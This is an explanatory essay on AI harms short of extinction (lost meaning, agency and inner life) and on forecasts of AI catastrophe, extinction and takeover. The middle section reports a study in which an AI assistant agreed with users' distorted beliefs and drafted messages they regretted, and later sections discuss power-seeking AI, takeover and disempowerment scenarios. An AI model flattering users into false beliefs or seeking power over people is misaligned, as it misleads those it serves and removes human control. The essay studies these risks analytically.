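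People could lose three different things. *Meaning* is a person's sense that their life has a point. *Personal agency* is the ability to direct one's own life, as distinct from a society's control over its future. *Inner life* includes a person's own reflection and attention, and its loss could, at the extreme, mean that no one has conscious experiences at all.

### Meaning in a world that does not need people

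Yampolskiy's *ikigai risk* is the loss of meaning that Grey and Segerie expect if AI becomes better than people at every activity that gives their lives purpose, such as art and research. IAI's *The Japanese philosophy that could save us from AI* reports that Yampolskiy discussed it on Lex Fridman's podcast, and suggests that losing one's ikigai could hurt more than losing a job.

No longer being needed is a harder problem than being outperformed, which is not enough on its own to cause a loss of meaning. Nearly everyone already knows that somebody else is better at whatever they do. People still enjoy chess, although a computer beat the world champion in 1997. In everyday Japanese, a grandchild or a vegetable garden can be someone's ikigai, or reason for living, and neither requires outperforming a machine.

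Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, explores that problem by supposing that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and share its wealth. Nobody then needs human effort for any practical purpose, a condition he calls "post-instrumentality". Hammerton (2024), reviewing the book, explains that human effort can become redundant to two degrees. In *shallow redundancy*, people lose only their paid work. Bostrom thinks they could cope by building a culture of leisure, in which schools prepare children for friendship, sport, nature and the arts instead of employment. In *deep redundancy*, people also lose the practical reasons for what they do in their free time. Someone who runs to stay fit could have tiny robots condition their body overnight, and someone who studies Spanish could have an AI edit the language into their brain.

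Bostrom is fairly optimistic even about deep redundancy, because lives could be full enough of pleasure and beauty to make up for a lack of meaning. AI could also set people challenges that stretched their abilities, which he calls "artificial purpose". Another review, Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, lists further candidates from the book, including honouring the traditions of one's elders and receiving a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from one person in particular. The last of these limits redundancy, because a more capable substitute would not satisfy, for example, a girl who wants her father to watch her school play.

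Whether this adds up to a meaningful life depends on what meaning is. On the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, it requires people to orient themselves towards the good in a way that produces value, which nobody could do if machines did everything better. Bostrom asks why loving and appreciating the good wouldn't be enough, and develops his own theory, on which it can be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom neither defends this theory against its rivals nor explains how to weigh pleasure against meaning, and so hasn't shown that the compensation would be sufficient.

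Arena Magazine raises a different difficulty: humans who lived to see such a world would themselves change. Bostrom agrees that human nature would become malleable. If so, people who felt useless could have the feeling removed. That would end their distress, but it would probably not give their lives a point.

The closest evidence comes from people who have lost their jobs or retired. In the early 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time than before, but they borrowed about half as many books from the library, even though it had stopped charging them. In a 2009 review of several hundred studies, Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser found psychological problems in 34% of unemployed people and 16% of employed people.

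Retirement has a different effect from unemployment. Ayse Yemiscigil and colleagues followed thousands of older Americans and reported in 2021 that retirement raised their sense of purpose, mostly among poorer people leaving jobs they disliked. Clemens Hetschko and colleagues found in German data that long-term unemployed people became markedly more satisfied with life when they reached retirement and were no longer classed as unemployed, although their days hardly changed. Much of the pain of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to meet others' expectations, and nobody would feel that pain if nobody were expected to work.

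This is encouraging about shallow redundancy, but it is very little evidence about deep redundancy. Retired people have careers to look back on, and many have families who rely on them. No study could include someone who grew up in a society where no one had ever needed anyone's work.

### Personal agency when the advice is good

In Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat—Just Not the Way You Think* (2023), the philosopher Nir Eisikovits argues that AI threatens how people live and understand themselves. People make daily judgements about whom to hire or what to watch, and he expects them to get worse at this as algorithms take over. Recommendation systems leave less room for the lucky accidents that people come to value, and chatbots may end the writing assignments through which students learn to think. He writes that humanity will survive, but in an impoverished way. He also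 dismissed catastrophic risks because AI could only carry out specific tasks, which is no longer true, though his point about judgement does not depend on that.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a more drastic version *enfeeblement*. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observed that civilisation lasts only because each generation teaches the next. He estimated that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what they needed to keep it going, or roughly 100 billion people multiplied by ten years each. Once machines can both store this knowledge and act on it, people have no practical reason to learn it. They would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", a phrase quoted in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026).

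Individuals often lose skills without harming civilisation. Most people in rich countries can't grow their own food, but they still eat because a few farmers can. Enfeeblement is different because the specialists would disappear too. The loss need not be permanent, because it would last only while hardly anybody wanted to relearn the skills. Russell therefore proposes a cultural remedy, an ethos that values ability and autonomy for their own sake.

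In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people would lose their autonomy even to a benevolent AI. If AI became much better than people at making decisions about jobs, partners and money, each person could follow its advice and live better, or decide for themselves and live worse. Most would follow it, their own judgement would weaken from lack of use, and institutions would come to distrust human decisions. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian to control the life of someone it considers incapable.

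Krook takes the case for delegation seriously. In a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers, which makes a right to drive badly hard to defend. But a car designed to prevent all harm might refuse to take its owner to a friend's birthday party on a wet night, and Krook sees no obvious point at which to stop delegating once the same reasoning extends to medicine, careers and love.

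The weak part of his argument is his explicit assumption that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy. He supports it with the "happy slave" of American pro-slavery writing, and quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, on how slaves sang most when they were unhappiest. Douglass's testimony shows that the slaves were not happy, so it can't settle whether autonomy would matter as much to people who really were happy and could leave. The comparison with conservatorship has a similar gap. A court appoints a guardian because someone can't manage their affairs, but a person could manage their affairs well and still do it worse than a superintelligence would. A judge also ended Spears's conservatorship, so the comparison is most frightening for a world in which people have nobody to appeal to.

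In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) make the related point that AI that does exactly what its users intend can also change what they intend. A system that tries to satisfy someone's preferences will succeed more often if those preferences become simple and predictable, so it might gradually narrow that person's ambitions without seeking power or lying. The person may not notice, because people can feel in control when they are not. In simple simulations, Mitelut and colleagues found that AI systems could change people's goals drastically even when their influence was one or two orders of magnitude weaker than other influences.

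They want developers to make AI protect agency as a separate goal, and they propose a way to measure it:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Each g is a goal that is open to a person and would be good for them. The function f scores the goal by how much it would contribute to their well-being and how able they are to achieve it. F is the person's total agency, the sum of these scores. Suppose someone has three goals that score 10 each, so F is 30. An AI's plan would raise one goal's score to 30 and cut the other two to 1 each. F would rise to 32, although the person would have little choice left.

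To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues take any goal that has lost value and multiply its new value by a penalty factor. With a factor of −10, the plan scores 30 − 10 − 10 = 10, well below 30, and the AI rejects it. But the formula fails if the plan destroys the two goals completely, because each is then worth 0, and 0 times any penalty is still 0. The plan would score 30, so wiping out a goal would score higher than nearly wiping it out. Penalising the size of the drop would avoid this. A deeper problem is that Mitelut and colleagues think people are poor judges of their own long-term agency and want AI systems increasingly to do the judging, which would delegate one more important decision to AI.

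### What present use of AI shows

The largest study of agency in real conversations is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week of December 2025. It defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really their own, or acts against their own values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest for severity. On a test set, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

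The team could rarely tell from a transcript what somebody truly valued, so it mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe kind was the potential to distort a user's picture of reality, for example by agreeing that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. It appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

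Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of all conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it. Some of them wrote, "It wasn't me." Most users who adopted false beliefs kept them. The true rates are probably higher, since few people return to a chatbot to report their regrets.

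Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of users giving feedback may have changed. The study has no comparison group for advice from other sources. People have long asked friends, priests and horoscopes for verdicts on their marriages, and nobody knows how often those verdicts misled them.

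Sharma and colleagues also distinguish agency from skill. A sailor who has GPS but can no longer navigate by the stars has lost a skill but not agency. Losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, work out what they value or act on those values.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments on how AI assistance affects people's skills. One group practised with a chatbot that would supply answers on request, and the other practised without it. After 10 to 15 minutes in total, everyone had to solve three final problems alone. Participants could skip a problem without penalty, so skipping was a sign of giving up.

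| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group | Solved alone: control group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first gap is probably too large, because the researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. With a proper pretest, the gap fell from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the control group. But these people chose how to use the chatbot. The few who said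 they had ignored it scored 89%, which suggests that the groups may have differed from the start, even though their pretest scores were similar.

Results from other trials are mixed. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand high-school students different kinds of help with mathematics. According to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI improved the students' practice but harmed their later unaided work, while a version that guided them without giving everything away largely avoided the harm. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for help with logic puzzles more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse once help was removed. The randomised experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found no such harm, and less educated participants who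 had used AI even did slightly better afterwards than those who had never had it. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), users who received feedback that prompted them to reflect on their reliance on AI performed close to the no-AI group when they worked alone. The harm therefore seems to depend heavily on whether people use AI to avoid thinking.

All these experiments measure short-term effects. The best-known evidence from the workplace is about experienced doctors looking for growths called adenomas during colonoscopies. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that after several clinics introduced AI, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%, a fall of about a fifth. Missed adenomas can become cancer. But the study was observational, so the patients or the workload may have changed too. An earlier randomised trial also found that the same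 class of AI did not help doctors detect more adenomas, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to doctors depending on useful help.

Surveys are even weaker evidence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews several in which heavy users of AI report or display less critical thinking, but notes that a survey taken at a single time can't establish that anyone's skills have declined. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) also treats long-term decline as a hypothesis that needs to be tested with studies over time.

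None of this can show what would happen to a whole civilisation. The experiments lasted minutes, whereas enfeeblement would take generations. They tested one person at a time, but a society can keep a skill alive in a small minority, change how schools teach or redesign the software. They also measured scores on fractions and puzzles, which do not show whether people still find their lives worthwhile.

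### Inner life and the civilisation without consciousness

Rousse thinks Russell named the right danger but misidentified what people stand to lose, because the capacity to care matters more than knowledge. He defines caring broadly, as finding that some things matter and acting accordingly. The definition is morally neutral, so it covers members of a drug cartel as much as doctors in a war zone.

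Rousse breaks caring down into four skills that people keep only by practising them. The first is receptivity, or letting something unplanned catch one's interest, as when people fall in love. The others are putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without a guarantee of success, and coordinating with others by making requests and keeping promises. The phrase "sexual harassment", for instance, helped women recognise a mistreatment they had each felt and organise against it. Rousse might say that if an AI had drafted a polite complaint for each of them, they would have missed the step from unease to commitment.

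This is a plausible account of how a person's reflection could diminish while they stayed busy and content. But the argument is philosophical, and Rousse offers no data on whether people care less than they used to. A chatbot that asks good questions could also help someone find words they would never have found alone, and he wants designers to build that kind of AI.

One small experiment comes close to testing his concern. Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at MIT had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, with a search engine or with no tools. In the first session, 15 of the 18 chatbot users couldn't correctly quote a line from the essay they had just finished, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The chatbot users had not thought much about their essays, but this doesn't show that they would think less about their own lives. People might sensibly hand over a dull essay so that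 they can think about something else.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a more extreme loss than a thin inner life, an advanced civilisation with no conscious beings at all. He called it "a Disneyland without children".

Competition could produce a world without conscious experience even if nobody wanted one. Suppose that minds run as software that people can copy and edit, and that the cheapest and most productive minds multiply fastest. A mind might first hand over its arithmetic to a specialised program, as people do now with calculators, then its language, its planning and finally the setting of its goals. Each replacement makes it more productive. If consciousness depends on how a whole mind fits together, and that arrangement is less efficient than a bundle of separate programs, then at some point experience would stop while the output of goods, discoveries and even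 art kept growing, with nobody to enjoy it.

The argument assumes that highly intelligent behaviour is possible without consciousness, which philosophers dispute, and that nobody restrains the competition, though a world government or a firm agreement could. Most worryingly, people might not be able to tell that this was happening. Scientists have no agreed test for consciousness, and a machine that learned from human writing could describe its feelings fluently whether or not it had any.

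### Whether these losses form a separate category

A type of loss needs its own category only if it can happen without the other types. This can be tested by asking whether people could suffer it while they survive and prosper, and whether they could suffer it while they keep political control. How bad the loss is depends partly on whether it is permanent and whether those affected would endorse it. Four hypothetical cases differ on these points.

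- **The long holiday.** AI does all the work and everyone receives a generous income. Elections are free and governments obey them. Half of all adults tell pollsters that their lives have no point.
- **The trusted adviser.** An honest AI advises people on jobs, partners and voting, and they always take its advice. After two generations hardly anyone can make a serious decision alone.
- **The finished thought.** AI drafts people's letters and settles their moral doubts before they have puzzled over them. They are cheerful, but they seldom reflect on anything.
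- **The empty succession.** People replace themselves one by one with machines that behave just as they did and feel nothing.

| Case | Do people survive and prosper? | Do they keep political control? | Is it permanent? | Do they endorse it? | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The long holiday | Yes, materially | Yes | Probably not, since they can change course | Many don't | Separate |
| The trusted adviser | Yes | Only on paper | Possibly | Yes, on the AI's advice | Overlaps with disempowerment |
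| The finished thought | Yes | At first | Unclear | Probably, without noticing | Separate, but could become the second case |
| The empty succession | No | Until the last people are gone | Yes | Some beforehand, nobody afterwards | Existential catastrophe |

When everyone loses personal agency, the result is hard to distinguish from humanity's collective loss of control, even if the AI never seeks power. One person who always follows an AI's advice loses agency without harming democracy, but if every voter does so, the AI in effect decides the election. Sharma and colleagues describe an intermediate stage, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, and the teams' work gradually stops expressing what the people in them value.

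In the fourth case, sentient life has ended, so by Greaves's standard it is an existential catastrophe, however intelligent the machines are. It is closer to extinction than to the other three cases.

Endorsement is the least reliable test. In the second and third cases, the loss changes the people who would be judging it. Their judgement beforehand is a poor guide too, because people tend to prefer whatever they are used to. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers whether they would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked, and most people say they wouldn't. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and nearly half said they would stay. People who recoil from a world run by AI may likewise be reacting to its unfamiliarity. The most convincing endorsement would come from people who had lived both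 ways and could still switch, which is possible in the first case but not in the fourth.

Krook considers such losses existential catastrophes, of the type Bostrom calls flawed realisations. Whether they are depends on whether other goods can make up for lost meaning or autonomy. Suppose the future is worth 100, and people keep only a tenth of the meaning or autonomy they have now. If meaning or autonomy is one good among several and provides 30 of the 100, they lose 27, which is far from existential. If the value of everything else in life is proportional to how much meaning or autonomy people have, they lose 90. If everything else then became three times as good, as it might in Bostrom's utopia, the future would be worth 213 on the first view and only 30 on the second. Nobody has settled which view is right, and Hammerton found that Bostrom's case for optimism leaves this question open.

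Yampolskiy's separate label usefully keeps a crisis of purpose out of the statistics on extinction. It fits the long holiday well but fits the loss of agency poorly, for the reason given in the second case. Using a single label for all four cases would hide the difference between boredom and the end of experience.

The evidence so far best supports the view that these are serious but ordinary harms. Earlier technologies also took over human skills, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that the research on them mostly counts against a general decline. By contrast, Imagining the Digital Future's *Will superstupidity be as dangerous as superintelligence?* includes one contributor's fear that people will come to respond "like idle machines" in a complex world. The past is a weaker guide here than usual, since no earlier tool could take over judgement in every part of life at once. But the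 harms researchers have measured are small or uncertain, and most look reversible.

Catholic teaching gives a different answer. According to Newsweek, Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) had stated the doctrine behind this, that people have dignity because God created them in his image, regardless of their abilities. On this view, a machine that outperforms people can't take their dignity away. People in the long holiday would be mistaken about their own worth, and their despair, though real, would have a remedy. Catholic teaching is also stricter about agency than most secular views. John Paul II taught in 1981 that people become more fully human through work, and Catholics hold each person responsible for their own conscience. Someone who let an AI settle their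 moral questions would be failing in that responsibility, even if every answer were right and they were content.

People seem most likely to adapt if they keep the power to choose. They could reserve some work for humans, or take up pursuits they value for the effort involved. Grey and Segerie wonder whether purpose that people preserve artificially could satisfy them. It often does already. For example, many people find it satisfying to run a marathon, even though they could cover the distance faster by car.

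## Estimates of how likely each outcome is

Few forecasters have given separate probabilities for a disaster that people survive, for extinction and for a permanent loss of control. Hardly anyone has tried to estimate the chance that people lose their sense of purpose.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were experts in AI or other relevant fields. The rest were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, mostly about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams and could win prizes for giving good written reasons for their forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as any fall in the world's population below 5,000. An EA Forum post written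 with the organisers gives the median forecasts of catastrophe and extinction caused by AI by 2100. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Group | AI catastrophe | AI extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |

Both groups thought that an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. The experts' estimate of the chance of extinction is about eight times the superforecasters', mainly because the experts thought a catastrophe was much more likely. The two groups' estimates of the chance of a catastrophe differ by a factor of 5.6, and their estimates of the chance that a catastrophe would cause extinction differ by a factor of 1.4.

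These shares are rough, because they compare two medians and nobody forecast the shares directly. An extinction that took fifty years might never meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Rodriguez estimates that 1,000 people or fewer could repopulate the world, so humanity might recover from some outcomes that the tournament counts as extinction.

The superforecasters thought a catastrophe caused by AI was much more likely to end in extinction than one caused by nuclear weapons or a pandemic. They gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the figure for AI, but only a 0.074% chance of causing extinction. So they expected fewer than one in fifty nuclear catastrophes to cause extinction, compared with almost one in five for AI and fewer than one in a hundred for pandemics. This fits the argument that an AI, unlike fallout or a virus, could seek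 out survivors.

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast. The fifth of superforecasters who did this best gave medians of 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, which puts extinction at about 5% of the catastrophe risk. Among the best fifth of AI experts, the share was 8%. These figures would make extinction a much smaller part of the danger, but they come from only 16 superforecasters and 5 experts, and skill at predicting other people's forecasts may have little to do with being right about AI.

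After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. The post attributes this rise to the assumption of advanced AI, but some of it may come from a change in the question. The follow-up asked about human extinction without specifying that AI was the cause, and superforecasters had already put extinction from all causes at 1%.

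### Forecasts that separate more outcomes

The tournament had no category for an AI takeover that most people survive. Paul Christiano's estimates from 2023 do. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most people die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same period at 46%. These figures overlap. He thought there was an 11% chance that a takeover would happen and most people would die because of it, and the rest follows by subtraction:

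| | Most people die | Most people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 11% | 11% |
| AI does not take over, but the future is ruined | 9% | 15% |

The four cells add up to 46%. Most people are still alive in 26 of those 46 percentage points, so Christiano thought that if humanity ruined its future, most people would be more likely to survive than die. The 15% covers cases such as people creating a permanent dystopia during a period of very rapid change.

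The 9% is the weakest entry because it counts every case in which "most people die" as irreversible. Christiano meant more than half, and a war that killed 60% of humanity would probably leave enough people to rebuild. To count all such cases, he assumed that mass death without a takeover was about as likely as extinction without one. He later admitted that this was imprecise and that he was unsure of his exact view. If only a third of the 9% were irreversible, his total would fall from 46% to 40%. That change is well within his stated uncertainty, since he said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another.

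The philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk in steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He put the chance at about 14% that by 2070 AI systems would seek power in unintended ways and do around a trillion dollars of damage. He then gave a 40% chance that this would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly everyone, and a 95% chance that such disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives about 5%. Unlike most forecasters, he gave a number for the step from a large disaster to a permanent loss, and he thought the disaster would more often stop short of that. But he gave almost no weight to the possibility that people would live well under AI rule, which is one of the main points in dispute.

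*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the most detailed breakdown. In April and May 2023 the study brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed. After eight weeks, the concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The study defined existential catastrophe as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, in which the population stays below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition left out dystopia and disempowerment. A reader of the EA Forum summary found the focus on extinction confusing, because he thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

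At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a longer list of outcomes. These are the medians for 2100:

| Outcome | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
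| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% |

"Very low well-being" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10. The actual figure for 2020 to 2022 was about 5.7.

The estimates for the three kinds of extinction add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the sceptics, a difference of more than 250 times. The estimates for the three outcomes that people survive add up to 8% and 7.5%, so two groups chosen because they disagreed about AI had almost the same view of how likely it was to do terrible harm without killing everyone. Sums of medians are unreliable, and the concerned group put the chance of at least one of the six outcomes at 35%, well above the 23.5% that its separate estimates add up to. Each group had 11 people, so a few different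 participants could also have changed the numbers a good deal, but errors of that size are small compared with the 250-fold difference on extinction.

The groups' estimates were also closer for the next thousand years. The concerned group put the chance of at least one of these outcomes at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics expected most of the danger to come after 2100.

### Questions about "extinction or permanent disempowerment"

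Most larger surveys have combined the outcomes that Rosenberg and colleagues separated. In late 2023, AI Impacts repeated its survey of machine learning researchers, with 2,778 respondents (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One version repeated the 2022 question about AI advances causing extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16%.

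A researcher who answers 10% might mean a 9% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of disempowerment, or the reverse, and the survey answer would be the same. With 8.2 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths from extinction is about 740 million in the first case and 82 million in the second. Someone who holds the first view should care a great deal about bunkers and pathogens, while someone who holds the second should care more about who controls armies and courts. Because the question uses the word "similarly", each respondent also has to decide which losses of control are bad enough to count.

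Even specialists interpret such questions differently. In February 2026, before the Summit on Existential Security, AI safety leaders who were attending estimated the chance of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another counted only futures in which few or none of humanity's values survive. A third did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no present-day humans were around. The first respondent would count a benevolent and permanent AI government as disempowerment and the other two probably would not, so the 25% median combines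 estimates of different events.

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the combined question to 241 language models, using AI Impacts' wording. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of researchers. In 88% of answers, the most likely cause given was loss of control over AI. Kauk didn't ask which of the two outcomes was more likely, and he thinks the answers probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys.

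Combined figures also change meaning when others repeat them. Grey and Segerie include Christiano's 46% in a list they introduce with a survey figure for "extinction risk", though they warn that definitions of doom vary. Christiano's figure for most people dying was less than half as high, and his figure for everyone dying would have been lower still.

A single definition of catastrophe can cover outcomes that differ even more. In June 2026 a group at MIT published the judgements of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10% chance of turning catastrophic within five years. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A loss of $100 billion is less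 than a thousandth of annual world output. The result is a good reason to expect serious trouble from AI soon, but it is almost no evidence about how likely collapse or extinction is.

### What the numbers are worth

Forecasters usually start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Humanity has never gone extinct or built a superintelligence, so there is no base rate for either. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff tried to work around this by looking at events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AI, such as the spread of a more intelligent species or the invention of a threatening technology.

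The difficulty is clearest with inventions, where the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Suppose people have made ten inventions that looked capable of ending humanity, and none of them did. The observed rate is zero, but few people would conclude that the next one is perfectly safe. Freitas-Groff uses a standard starting assumption that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record, which gives 0.5 / 11, or about 4.5%. An equally standard assumption adds one of each and gives 1 / 12, or about 8.3%, almost double the first estimate from the same evidence.

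Averaging his comparisons in different ways, Freitas-Groff gets between 0.03% and 4% for extinction by 2070, and between 16% and 26% for AI control of the resources people now have. The extinction range covers a factor of more than 100, so it's of little help in choosing between the experts' and the superforecasters' estimates. The gap between the extinction and control estimates is more informative. Newly dominant species and organisations have often taken a large share of resources, but have wiped out the others much less often. AI control of resources need not be bad for people, though, and he places existential risk between the two ranges.

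The wording of a question can greatly change the estimates people give. Grace and colleagues asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The median answer was 10%, compared with 5% when the question was about AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent if both groups held the same views, because a failure to control AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause the outcome. Wording affected the public's answers even more. In surveys connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of existential risk was 5% with one phrasing and about 1 in 15 million with another, which asked for odds and offered different examples.

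The institute has had trouble with wording too. *Introducing LEAP*, a report on its repeated surveys of an expert panel, first presented some answers as the probability of an event. The institute corrected the report after readers pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict what other people would later judge.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a more basic complaint, that asking researchers about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The complaint has some merit. When researchers describe their worries in their own words, as thousands did for Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, most write about more immediate social problems. But this is compatible with the survey's results, since someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry more about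 something she expects to happen next year.

Grace and colleagues' respondents also rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Misinformation ranked highest, while the scenario in which people struggle to find meaning after near-full automation of labour had the smallest share of respondents calling it an extreme concern. This is one of the few comparisons that include loss of meaning, but ratings of concern reflect both how likely an outcome is and how bad it would be.

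Estimates depend on who is asked at least as much as on what they are asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a nearly identical question from the audience of a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' median. People who go to such an event are already interested in the subject, and people who become AI safety leaders have usually concluded that the danger is large. One reader of the 2026 summit survey objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views. The tournament's experts were not a random sample either, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

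Forecasters have also done badly at predicting AI progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the tournament's superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the results that AI later achieved on four tests, and the experts gave 24.6%. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3% likely and experts 8.6%.

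The evidence doesn't show that the superforecasters' low figures for extinction are wrong as well. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, and people who did well on them were no more or less worried about the long run than people who did badly. Someone can also misjudge how fast AI improves but be right about how hard it is to kill everyone. The sceptics studied by Rosenberg and colleagues already gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. They doubted that it would then take over quickly, and their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

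The sceptics put 7.6% on one of the six bad outcomes happening before 2100, another 12% on it happening between 2100 and 2200, and 20% on the eight centuries after that. If AI is developing much faster than they assumed, they should move some of the later probability into this century. By their own estimates, most of the probability they moved would be for harms that people survive.

### Where the groups agree

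Every group that gave separate figures thought outcomes other than extinction were also worth worrying about. In the tournament, experts put the chance of a catastrophe short of extinction at about 9%, and superforecasters put it at 1.8%. The concerned group and the sceptics, using a broader definition, both put the chance of harms that people survive at about 8%. Christiano's estimate of 26% for a ruined future with most people alive is higher, partly because it includes losses of control that kill nobody.

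Forecasters disagree about whether an AI disaster would usually stop short of extinction. Their answer depends on whether they picture AI as a cause of accidents and wars or as an adversary. The tournament's participants and the sceptics thought it usually would. Greenblatt's later estimate of a 25% chance of extinction after a takeover is close to the share of AI disasters that the tournament's experts expected to end in extinction. But the concerned group thought extinction was about three times as likely as a disaster that killed half of humanity and spared the rest. They mostly had in mind an AI that kills people on purpose, which would have a reason to kill the survivors too.

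People who gave low estimates still took the subject seriously. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide extra money and researchers among the major risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. One sceptic in the later study wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

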